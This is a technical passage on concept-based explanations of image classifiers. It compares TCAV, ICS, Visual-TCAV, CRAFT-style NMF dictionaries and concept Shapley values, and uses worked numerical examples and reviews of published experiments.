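A single ICS value can be misleading too. Suppose the score depends only on a₂, and the image differs from the baseline only in a₁, with activation (4, 0) against (0, 0). The score is the same for both, but the direction (1, 1)/√2 has a displacement of 4/√2 and a slope of 1/√2, so its ICS is 2. The perpendicular direction (1, −1)/√2 gets −2, which brings the total to zero, but a user who tests only the first concept will not see that. A concept gets a positive ICS when the activation has moved partly along v and the score rises partly along v, even if the movement and the rise involve different components of v. The values have no upper bound for the same reason, though Schrouff and colleagues rarely saw any above 1.

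### Coloured bars and pasted objects

The bar images give a test with a known answer, because changing a bar's colour alters the orientation network's output by only about 0.1 percentage points on average. Colour was nevertheless significant under TCAV. Using a black image as the baseline, Schrouff and colleagues found ICS values near zero for colour. The values for orientation were about 50 percentage points for vertical bars and −50 for horizontal ones. The data come from *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect* (Goyal, Shalit and Kim, 2019), which had already reported the same failure of TCAV. When red appeared in 60% of one class and 40% of the other, the true effect of colour on the classifier in that paper was 0.00, but its TCAV score was 0.76.

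For a harder test, Schrouff and colleagues used BAM, a dataset of 90,000 images in which objects such as dogs and backpacks are pasted onto scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Objects and scenes are balanced, so neither predicts the other. One network classifies the object and another classifies the scene. The concept "dog" should therefore affect the object network's predictions but not the scene network's.

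The researchers measured this by taking the concept's class score in the network that needs it and subtracting its highest score for any class in the network that does not. For ICS, a larger contrast between the two scores is better. For TCAV, the ideal is 0.5, because a relevant concept should score 1 and an irrelevant one 0.5. The two methods can therefore be compared on how stable their contrasts are, but not on how large they are.

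In the last layer of a ResNet50, the median contrast for ICS was between 0.73 and 0.92 for all six concepts tested, with narrow intervals when the researchers refitted the directions. The TCAV contrast was unstable, with an interval from 0 to about 1 for most concepts. The measure somewhat disadvantages TCAV, because a single class that scores 1 by chance in the wrong network is enough to reduce the contrast to 0.

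ICS had no such advantage in the earliest layer tested. Its interval excluded zero for only one of the six concepts, "bird", where the contrast was only 0.09. TCAV separated the two networks for "bamboo forest" and "bedroom", and its contrast for "bedroom" was 0.55, close to the ideal.

### Zebras and basketball

The true importance of each concept is unknown for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so the results can only be checked for plausibility. Schrouff and colleagues scored 100 zebra pictures at the last layer of an EfficientNet, with a white image as the baseline. "Striped" and "horse" scored high under both TCAV and ICS. "Zigzagged" and "dotted" had TCAV scores of 0.0002 and 0.176, which a user would read as evidence against *zebra*. But their ICS values overlapped with those of directions fitted to shuffled labels, which suggests that the two concepts played no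 role. In three hand-picked photographs, "striped" became more important and "horse" less important as the camera came closer to the animal.

The contributions in the earlier basketball example were also ICS values. The null results for perceived gender and race are hard to interpret because some concept directions were better than others. The classifiers for ball, hoop, floor and jersey were about 99% accurate, compared with 94% for gender and 75% for race. A poorly fitted direction pulls ICS towards zero, so the null result for race may partly reflect a bad direction. Schrouff and colleagues say that the result does not prove that the network is unbiased.

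In their user study, people predicted a network's answers better when they saw ICS values for each image as well as for the class.

### Choosing a baseline for a concept

An image meant to carry no information can still produce a confident prediction. The orientation network gave a white image a 100% probability of showing a vertical bar. With that image as the baseline, there is no change in probability to explain for a vertical bar that also gets 100%. Random noise was no more neutral, because the network gave most noise images a probability near 0% or 100%. The average activation of the dataset produced a probability of 1% to 6%, depending on the layer.

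To get a neutral prediction by construction, one can search for the activation closest to the image at which the network is undecided. For the last layer of a two-class network, this baseline also has a closed form. If w is the weight vector of the class, the nearest undecided activation lies in the direction of w, and so does the average gradient. Each of the two factors in ICS then contributes one cosine of the angle between v and w, which gives

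$$\mathrm{ICS}(v)=\cos^2(v,w)\,\bigl(p-\tfrac12\bigr)$$

where p is the predicted probability. Nothing in this formula depends on how much of the concept the image contains. A close-up of stripes and a distant zebra get the same score for "striped" if the network is equally sure of both. The square also removes the sign. A concept that counts against the class, with a cosine of −0.5, gets 0.25 × 0.48 = +0.12 in an image with p = 0.98. A neutral prediction is therefore not the same as a neutral amount of the concept.

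The baseline affects both the size of the scores and their order. The following contrasts come from the last layer of the ResNet50 on the pasted images:

| Concept | Remove a fixed amount (λ = 100) | Black image | Undecided network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Dog | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Bedroom | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Bamboo forest | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

For "dog", the largest value is 15 times the smallest. The four concepts rank in the same order in the first two columns and in reverse order in the third.

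Subtracting the concept from an activation may produce one that doesn't correspond to any image without stripes, even though subtraction seems closest to what "without stripes" means. Schrouff and colleagues reflected activations across the concept classifier's boundary, which changed its output from "present" to "absent", and then searched for images that produce the reflected activations. They could find images that looked identical to the originals, with no visible change in the concept, and for which the network's prediction had not changed.

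### Too few concept images

Using fewer concept images hurts ICS more than it hurts a sign count. When Schrouff and colleagues cut the number of examples per activation dimension from 30 to 0.1 on the bar images, the contrast fell from 45% to 15%. In large networks, naive use of ICS could give values below 0.1%.

With an image baseline, v appears twice in the formula, so an error in the direction counts twice. If Δ and G both point along the true concept direction and the fitted direction has a cosine of 0.3 with it, ICS shrinks to 0.09 of its proper value, though the sign of the sensitivity is still correct. A random direction in d dimensions has a typical cosine of about 1/√d with any given vector, so its ICS is on the order of 1/d of the maximum. This largely explains why irrelevant concepts get values near zero, but badly fitted relevant concepts get them too.

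When the baseline removed a fixed amount of the concept, adding flipped and recoloured copies of the concept images raised the contrast, mainly in deeper layers. When the baseline was a black image, the contrast improved only slightly. A low ICS in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use the concept there.

### Visual-TCAV

De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, combine integrated gradients with concept directions in a different order. They first compute the contribution of each entry of the activation and then ask how much of it belongs to the concept. The method applies to convolutional layers, whose activation is a stack of grids called feature maps. Each map responds to one pattern and has one entry per location in the image. Write F_i(s) for the value of map i at location s. The score takes six steps:

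1. Subtract the mean activation of random images from that of the concept images, and average the result over locations. This gives one number p_i per feature map, which measures how strongly the map goes with the concept.
2. Locate the concept in the image with the map M(s) = max(0, Σ_i p_i F_i(s)). Rescale it to M̂(s), which is 0 at a level typical of random images and 1 at a level typical of concept images, and cut off anything outside that range.
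3. Apply integrated gradients to the logit of class k, with an activation of all zeros as the baseline. This gives a contribution IG_i(s) for every entry, and the contributions add up to the rise in the logit.
4. Set negative contributions to zero and rescale the positive ones so that they add up to r_k. This is the rise in the logit of class k divided by the largest rise of any class, or zero if the logit of class k has fallen.
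5. Set negative p_i to zero and divide by the largest, which gives weights p̂_i between 0 and 1.
6. Add up the rescaled contributions, weighted by feature map and by location:

$$\text{score}=\sum_s \hat M(s)\sum_i \hat p_i\,\widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i(s)$$

Suppose the zebra logit rises by 10, more than any other class's logit, so r_k = 1. At the animal's flank, two feature maps contribute 6 and 2. In the background they contribute 1 and 3, and a third map contributes −2. The positive contributions add up to 12. If the "striped" weights for the three maps are 1, 0.25 and 0, and the concept map is 1 on the flank and 0 elsewhere, the score is (6 + 0.25 × 2)/12 = 0.54.

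The class score is again a mean, usually over 200 images. For concepts that appear only sometimes, such as pews in churches, the mean covers only images that contain them.

Working entry by entry avoids the false credit described earlier. When the image differs from the baseline only in a₁ and the score depends only on a₂, both entries contribute zero, so every concept scores zero. But the rescaling loses information. If the third map had contributed −11 instead of −2, the zebra logit would have risen by only 1, yet "striped" would still score 0.54 as long as no other logit rose more. A concept that lowers the class's logit also cannot get a negative score, so users cannot distinguish it from one that has no effect.

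The scores also do not add up across concepts. A feature map can have a weight of 1 for both "car" and "wheel", and its contribution then counts in full for each. De Santis and colleagues state that users should not sum the scores, and that the method cannot show whether a list of concepts is exhaustive. Users can still examine individual errors with the scores. When a network labelled a photograph of an ox as a dalmatian, "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score.

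Visual-TCAV is less sensitive to the baseline than ICS. In three networks, De Santis and colleagues replaced the zero activation with the average activation of random images, and then with noise. The scores moved by 0.01 to 0.03 on average, and the rank correlation across images stayed at 0.97 or higher. This is probably partly because step 4 gives the class with the largest rise a total of 1 whatever the baseline. The correlation is also across images for the same concept, so it does not rule out changes in the order of concepts.

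The method also needs fewer concept images. Cutting them from 120 to 30 for "striped", and from 75 to 30 for "steeple", changed the class score by less than 0.01 on average. Averaging over locations helps because, in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet50, it leaves 2,048 numbers to estimate instead of 100,352.

Even mixing 30 random images into 30 concept images had little effect, but this follows largely from the formulas. The random images halve the difference of means without changing its direction on average, and dividing by the largest weight in step 5 undoes the halving. The test doesn't measure the effect of systematic errors, such as using concept images in which horses always stand in fields.

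Other methods also combine attribution with concept directions. *Decompose the model* (2024) extends integrated gradients to measure how much a concept vector contributes to a class and to the concept vectors of later layers. *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* (2024) projects the attribution at a layer onto the concept direction, which filters out whatever is unrelated to the concept.

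### Five networks and three tags

To test Visual-TCAV against a known answer, De Santis and colleagues trained five small networks to recognise cucumbers, taxis and zebras. They added tags to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images, depending on the network. Each tag was a letter in a coloured square: C for cucumbers, T for taxis and Z for zebras. The more images carried a tag, the more a network could rely on it instead of the object.

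The researchers then gave each network 200 images per class with the wrong tag. Low accuracy on these images means that the network relies more on the tag than on the object. Accuracy fell as the share of tagged training images rose, and it fell fastest for cucumbers, which carried the T tag and which the networks mistook for taxis. The Visual-TCAV scores for "cucumber" and the T tag closely followed this pattern. TCAV gave sensible scores for the network trained without tags, but for the other four it gave high scores to both objects and tags.

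Surprisingly, the network trained on fully tagged images did not use the Z tag, and labelled any image without a C or a T as a zebra. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the Z tag a score near zero. But it cannot attribute the zebra prediction to the absence of the other two tags, because with a baseline of all zeros, a feature map with zero activation contributes nothing.

Accuracy on wrongly tagged images is only an approximate ground truth. It shows whether the model follows the object or the tag when they conflict, but not what share of the score to attribute to each.

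### Which change makes the difference?

De Santis and colleagues attribute TCAV's failure on the tags to its use of signs alone. Their experiment cannot establish this, because Visual-TCAV changes two things at once. It replaces the slope at the image with a contribution, and it replaces the count of positive values with a mean. The comparison between ICS and TCAV has the same problem. The two changes allow four combinations:

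| Value for each image | Share of positive values | Mean size |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the image | TCAV | Mean sensitivity |
| Integrated along a path | Obadic and colleagues | ICS, Visual-TCAV |

Averaging sensitivities and integrating gradients solve different problems. In the saturation example, the mean sensitivity is −0.1, so averaging does not help, and only integration recovers the 4.9. When stripes raise the logit by 5 per unit and grass raises it by 0.01, the mean sensitivity already separates them, so integration is unnecessary.

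No experiment in either paper scores all four combinations against a known answer. The closest is a plot of raw sensitivities in the bar experiment. Schrouff and colleagues note that these sensitivities were smaller for colour than for orientation, even in layers where TCAV found both significant. Averaging them would therefore have ranked the two concepts correctly without integration. The same may hold for the basketball concepts, because the logit is linear at the last layer, so each concept has a single slope there.

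Other work changes one part of TCAV at a time, but without a suitable test of the change. *Contrastive Pretraining for Visual Concept Explanations of Socioeconomic Outcomes* (Obadic, Levering and colleagues, 2024) uses integrated gradients but keeps the count of signs, in networks that predict income and liveability from aerial images. It does not compare the result with ordinary TCAV. α-TCAV changes only how images are combined and, like the sign count, does not measure the size of an effect.

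The software library Captum lets users choose the attribution method independently of the class score, according to its *Concept-based Interpretability*. It reports the score both as a count of signs and as a magnitude. The library's example, *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model*, scores stripes in 50 zebra images using slopes averaged along a path but not multiplied by the displacement. The share of positive values was between 0.98 and 1 in all three layers with both sets of random images. In one layer, however, the magnitude was 2.20 with one set and 1.08 with the other, so the size of an effect can vary by a factor of two even when its sign is nearly constant.

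Visual-TCAV also fits the direction differently, using a difference of means instead of TCAV's usual linear classifier. Pahde and colleagues found that this choice alone affects the TCAV score. They tested concepts that their networks were known to depend on, so the score should have been as far as possible from the neutral value of 0.5. In two of the networks, the difference of means gave such a score, while the classifier's direction gave one closer to 0.5.

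## Contributions of a set of extracted concepts

ICS scores each concept direction separately, so the attributions of overlapping directions can add up to more than the rise in the class score. In the earlier example with the class score a₁ + a₂ and the activation (2, 1), the attributions of the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) added up to 4.8, but the score rose by only 3. If we instead write the activation as a weighted sum of the two directions, 1.25 × (1, 0) + 1.25 × (0.6, 0.8), the first term adds 1.25 to the score and the second adds 1.75, for a total of 3.

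*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) builds a general framework on this idea. An algorithm first extracts a set of concepts that together approximate the activations. Any attribution method can then score the concepts as it would score pixels.

### Activations as sums of concepts

Put the activations of n images into a matrix A, one row per image. The algorithm looks for k concept directions v₁, …, v_k, which form the columns of a matrix V, and for a matrix U of coefficients such that

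$$A\approx UV^{\mathsf T},\qquad\text{or for one image}\qquad a\approx u_1v_1+\dots+u_kv_k$$

V is called the dictionary, and each row u of U gives the amount of each concept in one image. The usual algorithms all minimise the squared error of this approximation, but under different constraints. *K-means* groups the activations into clusters and replaces each activation with the centre of its cluster, so every activation has exactly one concept. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) requires the directions to be perpendicular and picks those along which the activations vary most. *Non-negative matrix factorisation* (NMF) allows no negative numbers in U or V, so concepts cannot cancel each other out. A *sparse autoencoder* trains a network to compute the coefficients and allows only a few of them to be nonzero.

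Fel and colleagues compared the first three algorithms on ten classes of ImageNet, using 16,000 images per class. For the penultimate layer of ResNet50 they report:

| Algorithm | Relative error | Share of coefficients that are zero | Change in directions between subsets of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |

The relative error is the length of the part of the activation that the concepts miss, divided by the length of the whole activation. PCA always has the smallest error for a given number of concepts, but its directions change the most when the data change. It can also miss a concept that every image shares, such as the head in a class of dogs, because it finds directions of variation. Fel and colleagues favour NMF, which is almost as accurate as PCA, much more stable and, according to earlier studies, easier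 for people to interpret.

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) also uses NMF, applying it to random crops of the images that a network assigns to a class. For a new image, the user keeps the dictionary fixed and solves for the non-negative coefficients that best reproduce the image's activation. In one example, a ResNet50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants, which are common in photographs of people shovelling.

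### Scoring the coefficients

To score the concepts, the user feeds the reconstructed activation into the rest of the network. The class score is then a function of the k coefficients in u, y(u) = g_k(uVᵀ), and each attribution method gives a different importance score. In the formulas below, u′ is a baseline, m contains one random number between 0 and 1 for each concept, and u⊙m contains the coefficients, each multiplied by its random number.

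| Method | Score of concept i |
|---|---|
| Gradient, as in TCAV | $\partial y/\partial u_i$ |
| Gradient times input | $u_i\,\partial y/\partial u_i$ |
| Integrated gradients | $(u_i-u'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial u_i}\bigl(u'+\alpha(u-u')\bigr)\,d\alpha$ |
| Occlusion | $y(u)-y(u\text{ with }u_i=0)$ |
| RISE | $\mathbb E\bigl[y(u\odot m)\mid m_i=1\bigr]$ |
| Total Sobol index, as in CRAFT | $\mathbb E_{m_{\sim i}}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_{m_i}\,y(u\odot m)\bigr]\,/\,\mathrm{Var}\,y(u\odot m)$ |

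By the chain rule, the gradient equals ∇g_k(uVᵀ) · v_i. This is the sensitivity that TCAV uses, but evaluated at the reconstructed activation instead of the original one.

Integrated gradients follows the straight line from the baseline u′ to u. The appendix of Fel and colleagues' paper gives this path, but the main text prints one from u − u′ to u′. The difference has no effect with their baseline of zero, because both paths then cover the same line in opposite directions.

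RISE weakens all concepts at random except concept i, and averages the resulting scores. The Sobol index uses the same kind of random weakening but measures variance. With m₋ᵢ (written m with subscript ~i in the table) for the random numbers of the other concepts, the calculation has three steps:

1. Hold the numbers in m₋ᵢ fixed and measure how much the score varies as m_i changes.
2. Average this variance over many choices of m₋ᵢ.
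3. Divide by the variance of the score when all the numbers change at once.

A concept that the network ignores gets 0. The index is called "total" because it includes the concept's interactions with other concepts, and each interaction counts in full for every concept involved. If the score is the product of two coefficients that both equal 1, each concept gets 4/7, so the indices add up to more than 1. *CRAFT* introduced the index for concepts because gradients in large networks are noisy, and get noisier the farther the chosen layer is from the output.

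These methods can disagree when the class function is nonlinear. At the penultimate layer, where it is linear, most of them reduce to the same quantity.

### The exact case at the penultimate layer

At this layer the logit of class k is w · a + b, where w is the weight vector of the class and b its bias. Let r be the residual, the part of the activation that the concepts fail to reproduce, so that a = Σ u_i v_i + r. Substituting this into the logit gives

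$$g_k(a)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}u_i\,(v_i\cdot w)\;+\;r\cdot w\;+\;b$$

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) already used this decomposition. Each concept adds its coefficient times a fixed number, v_i · w, to the logit. That number is the logit's sensitivity to the concept, and its sign alone determines whether the TCAV score is 1 or 0.

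The contribution of concept i to one image, relative to a coefficient of zero, is c_i = u_i(v_i · w). Since the second factor is constant, the average over a class is simply

$$\bar c_i=\bar u_i\,(v_i\cdot w)$$

where ū_i is the mean coefficient of the concept in that class. Here the step from per-image scores to a class score involves no approximation. The mean of the contributions is the contribution of the mean coefficient.

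For example, suppose that a class *zebra* contains only two photographs, A and B, and that the dictionary has four concepts:

| Concept | Sensitivity v·w | Coefficients in A and B | Contributions in A and B | Mean contribution | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 3 | 2 and 1 | 6 and 3 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Horse-like body | 1 | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Grass | 0.5 | 4 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
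| Water | −2 | 0 and 1 | 0 and −2 | −1 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 11 in photograph A and 5 in photograph B. If the bias is −1 and the residual contributes 0.4 and −0.3, the logits are 10.4 and 3.7. Unlike the TCAV score, the mean contribution separates stripes from grass. However, it ranks stripes above the horse-like body, which is the wrong order for photograph B.

Contributions also have the practical advantage that, unlike sensitivities, they don't depend on the lengths of the extracted directions. These lengths are often arbitrary, because one can double v_i and halve u_i without changing the reconstruction. This doubles the sensitivity to u_i but leaves the contribution unchanged. A ranking by sensitivity is therefore only meaningful after rescaling all directions to the same length.

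The contributions still depend on the baseline. Zero is a natural baseline for NMF, where a coefficient of zero means the concept is absent. In PCA, coefficients usually measure deviations from the average activation, so zero means an average amount of the concept.

For photograph B, the methods give these scores:

| Method | Stripes | Horse-like body | Grass | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | −2 |
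| Gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion | 3 | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| RISE | 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.14 |

Gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion all return the contribution c_i, consistent with what Ancona and colleagues proved for linear models. Fel and colleagues' appendix gives half of c_i for integrated gradients because of a differentiation error. That result violates the completeness axiom, since the contributions would add up to only half of the change in the score. The error does not change the ranking.

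RISE gives each concept a score equal to half its contribution plus the constant b + ½Σc_j, which is 1.5 for this photograph. Water therefore gets a positive score even though it lowers the logit. RISE scores rank the concepts within an image correctly, but their signs don't show whether a concept raises or lowers the logit, and the constant changes from image to image.

The Sobol index of concept i, by contrast, is c_i²/Σc_j². Each random number has a variance of 1/12, so concept i alone produces a variance of c_i²/12. Squaring removes the sign. Water ranks above grass because removing it would change the logit more, even though the logit would increase. Dividing by the sum removes the scale, so an index of 0.5 can represent a large contribution in one image and a small one in another.

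In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the class mean on a much larger scale. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 concepts on the activations of DINOv2, an image network that learns without labels. They scored each concept for a linear classifier on top of DINOv2 by multiplying the concept's mean coefficient by its fixed weight for the class. All classes share this dictionary, so one can compare a concept's scores across classes. With a separate dictionary for each class, as in CRAFT, "grass" in one class is a different direction from "grass" in another.

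For several animal classes, the three highest-scoring concepts included one that the researchers call "Elsewhere". It is active all over the image except on the animal, so most people would call it "background". But when the researchers masked parts of the image at random, they found that the concept depended most on the animal, and it disappeared when they removed the animal. The concept's contribution was exact for the linear classifier, but a user who named the concept after where it was active would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relies on background.

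### What the optimality theorems prove

Fel and colleagues evaluate importance scores with three tests, which they adapted from tests for pixels:

- *Concept deletion* sets the coefficients to zero one at a time, starting with the most important concept, and records the class score after each step. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is better.
- *Concept insertion* starts with all coefficients at zero and restores the most important concepts first. A large area is better.
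- *Concept fidelity* (C-μFidelity) removes random sets of concepts, all of the same size. It measures the correlation between the drop in the score and the sum of the removed concepts' importance scores. The best possible value is 1.

They prove that, at the penultimate layer, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE achieve the best possible result on deletion and insertion. A second theorem states that the same four methods achieve a correlation of 1 on concept fidelity.

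The published proof of the first theorem uses matroids, structures from combinatorics for which greedy choices are optimal, but a simpler argument also works. Removing a set of concepts from a linear function lowers the score by the sum of their contributions, so removing the largest contributions first gives the lowest possible score after any number of removals. Every method that ranks concepts by c_i is therefore optimal. The fidelity theorem holds for any importance score of the form s·c_i + t, where s is positive and both s and t are the same for all concepts. This covers RISE, because its constant adds the same amount to every set of a given size.

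The reconstructed logit of photograph B is 4 (its contributions of 5 plus the bias of −1). Removing concepts in different orders changes it as follows:

| Ranking by | Order of removal | Logit before and after each removal |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Body, stripes, grass, water | 4, 0, −3, −3, −1 |
| Gradient | Stripes, body, grass, water | 4, 1, −3, −3, −1 |
| Total Sobol index | Body, stripes, water, grass | 4, 0, −3, −1, −1 |

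The ranking by contribution gives values at least as low as the other two rankings at every step. The Sobol ranking would be equally good if no contribution were negative. NMF does not guarantee this, because the classifier's weights can be negative even though NMF's coefficients and directions cannot.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* cites the result to justify ranking concepts by their mean contribution to a class, although the theorems concern single images. The argument carries over to a class if one removes the concepts in the same order from every image and records the average logit, because each removal then lowers the average by the concept's mean contribution. For an individual image, this shared order can be worse than the image's own order. In the example, the shared order removes stripes first, but the best first choice for photograph B is the horse-like body.

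Optimality on these tests does not mean that the dictionary contains the right concepts. The theorems hold for any dictionary, even one made of random directions. Suppose the activation is (3, 1) and the class weights are (1, 2), so the logit is 5 without a bias. Two dictionaries both reproduce the activation exactly:

| Dictionary | Coefficients | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 3 and 1 | 3 and 2 |
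| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 2 and 1 | 2 and 3 |

Both sets of contributions are optimal for their own dictionary, but the direction (1, 0) contributes 3 with the first and 2 with the second, and drops from first place to second. A concept's contribution therefore depends on the other concepts in the dictionary, unlike its sensitivity, which is 1 in both cases. This matters in practice because NMF can have several solutions. *CRAFT* reports little variation between runs in its deletion and insertion tests, but notes that nothing guarantees a unique dictionary.

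The theorems also apply only to the logit, not the probability, which can move in the opposite direction. To explain why the network scored one class higher than another, one can replace w with the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. The difference between the two logits is still linear, so the contributions to it are exact and the theorems still hold.

*CRAFT* compared ranking concepts by Sobol index with ranking them by TCAV score in an experiment on 100,000 ImageNet images, repeated with five random seeds. Deletion and insertion curves were steeper for the Sobol index, both with NMF and with three other ways of extracting concepts. One would expect this at the penultimate layer, where many concepts have the same TCAV score. The experiment is weaker evidence that Sobol indices are better than contributions, because it did not rank concepts by contribution.

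### Earlier layers

Fel and colleagues repeated their measurements on the outputs of four successive blocks of ResNet50. The extracted concepts generally scored best in the last block on quality measures such as reconstruction error and stability. Decompositions near the end of the network also scored better on deletion, insertion and fidelity, averaged over eight attribution methods. Fel and colleagues therefore recommend NMF at the penultimate layer, combined with integrated gradients.

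Part of this trend probably has causes other than the importance scores. A deletion curve depends on both the dictionary and the ranking, and the dictionaries were better in later layers. Setting a coefficient to zero in an early layer may also create an activation that no real image would produce, which the many nonlinear layers that follow can process unpredictably.

At the penultimate layer, different concepts can blend into one, because a classifier has to separate its classes by the last layer and so tends to merge the activations of images from the same class. *CRAFT* splits an unclear concept by taking the 10% of crops with the highest coefficient for it and factorising their activations from an earlier layer into sub-concepts. When asked whether the concept or the sub-concept fitted a crop better, 73 people chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time. However, the sub-concepts' contributions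 to the logit no longer have an exact formula.

### What the concepts leave out

The term r · w in the formula for the logit is the contribution of the residual r, the part of the activation that the dictionary misses. The relative error of 0.57 for NMF on ResNet50 means that the residual has about a third of the activation's squared length. We can't tell from this how much of the logit is missing, because that also depends on the direction of the residual. Even a large residual contributes nothing if it is perpendicular to w. A small residual can matter a great deal if it points in the same direction as w. For example, a residual of length 1 has only 1% of the squared length of an activation of length 10, but it contributes 5 to the logit if w has length 5 and the same direction.

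Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) showed in *FACE* that such errors can change predictions. For images that a ResNet-34 classified correctly, they replaced the activations with their reconstructions and ran the rest of the network on them. With CRAFT's concepts, accuracy for the class *train* fell from 100% to 40%. For most of those images, the contributions therefore added up to the logit of a reconstruction that the network no longer classified as a train.

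Zhang and colleagues had found much smaller losses on average. With at least 30 concepts per class, replacing activations with reconstructions from PCA or NMF reduced accuracy by 2% to 5%. Their test considered only the top five classes as possible answers, which makes it easier to pass, and an average over many classes can look good even if the reconstruction fails badly on a few of them.

Bhusal and colleagues propose to extract concepts that preserve the predictions too. With p for the network's class probabilities on the original activations and q for those on the reconstructions, their method, FACE, minimises

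$$\tfrac12\,\lVert A-UV^{\mathsf T}\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)$$

where U and V are non-negative, as in NMF. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical, and λ sets its weight. FACE's reconstructions kept 100% accuracy in all the classes tested. This is partly by design, since the method fits the dictionary to the network's predictions. Preserving the predictions also does not settle how to divide the logit among the concepts. In the example with the activation (3, 1), both dictionaries preserve the logit perfectly and still disagree about the contribution of (1, 0).

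Another option is to report the missing part as a separate contribution. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) represents each concept by several directions instead of one, and adds a component that contains everything perpendicular to all the concepts. The contributions of the concepts and of this component add up exactly to the logit minus the bias. Because the sum is linear, these contributions are also the components' Shapley values. In a photograph of a police van, concepts that appeared to represent windows, livery, blue lights, buildings and tyres all contributed positively. Only the additional component, which mainly covered the background, contributed negatively.

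Vielhaben and colleagues also measure concept-set completeness for a class directly from the network's weights. With w⊥ for the part of the weight vector that is perpendicular to all the concepts, their score is

$$\eta=1-\frac{|w_\perp|^2}{|w|^2}$$

In most of their experiments, they added concepts until η reached 0.5. Half of the squared length of the weight vector then lies outside the span of the concepts. The share of the logit that the concepts leave out can be very different from half, because η is calculated from the weights and the concepts alone, without the activations. For example, with weights (1, 1) and a single concept (1, 0), η is 0.5. The concept accounts for the whole logit of an image with activation (4, 0), but for none of the logit of an image with activation (0, 4).

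Much larger dictionaries also leave a residual. The 32,000 concepts for DINOv2 account for a little over 88% of the variance of its activations, with eight concepts active per image patch. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that the residual in language models is far from random. A linear function of the activation could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. Larger autoencoders mostly had high errors on the same passages of text as smaller ones.

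A residual with this much structure may not average out over a class. In the zebra example, the residual contributed 0.4 and −0.3, so its mean was only 0.05. If it had contributed 0.4 to every photograph, the class mean would also be 0.4, however many photographs the user added. Users can check by computing the mean of r · w and listing it next to the concepts' mean contributions.

Published figures for the unexplained part are a poor substitute for this check. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns that they measure different things. Some measure the share of the activations' variance that the concepts miss. Others measure how much of the concepts' influence on one another and on the output passes through the error terms. Neither kind measures how much the residual adds to the logit of a particular class.

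## Shapley values for concepts: one game per image or one for the class

At the penultimate layer, removing a concept changes the logit by the same amount whichever other concepts are present. At earlier layers this need not hold. Stripes may raise the zebra logit only if the image also contains a horse-like body, and there are then several ways to divide the joint effect. The Shapley value offers one rule. With concepts as the players, the payoff of a subset S in one image can be the class score when the concepts in S keep their coefficients and all others take a baseline value:

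$$\mathrm{val}_x(S)=g_k\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}u_iv_i+\sum_{i\notin S}u'_iv_i\Bigr)$$

### Averaging the payoffs or averaging the values

To score a whole class, one can compute the Shapley values of each image and average them. Alternatively, one can average the payoffs over the m images of the class and compute Shapley values once, for the averaged payoff Val. Both routes give the same answer. Write c_S for the factorial weight that the Shapley formula gives to the subset S. Then

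$$\phi_i(\mathrm{Val})=\sum_{S}c_S\,\frac1m\sum_x\bigl[\mathrm{val}_x(S\cup\{i\})-\mathrm{val}_x(S)\bigr]=\frac1m\sum_x\phi_i(\mathrm{val}_x)$$

The second step swaps the two sums. This works because c_S depends only on the number of concepts and the size of S, not on the image. The argument requires all images to share one list of concepts. It also holds for any subset of a class, such as zebras photographed from the side.

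Shapley values computed for the average image can't replace the average of the Shapley values computed for each image, because the two can differ. Suppose the score is u₁²u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the coefficients of two concepts, and the class has two images with coefficients (1, 1) and (3, 1). Their scores are 1 and 9. With a baseline of zero, removing either concept brings the score to zero, so each concept gets half the score. That is 0.5 in the first image and 4.5 in the second, for an average of 2.5. The average image has coefficients (2, 1) and a score of 4, so each concept gets 2.

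The payoff can also be a measure of the model's performance instead of its output. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) describes local and global Shapley values as the same calculation with different payoffs, the prediction for local values and a measure of performance for global ones. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) uses the reduction in the model's loss, a measure of its error, and calls the result SAGE. Loss is also an average over images, so a SAGE value is the mean of per-image Shapley values if each image's payoff is the reduction in its own loss. The same is true of accuracy, to which each image contributes 1 if it is classified correctly and 0 if it is not.

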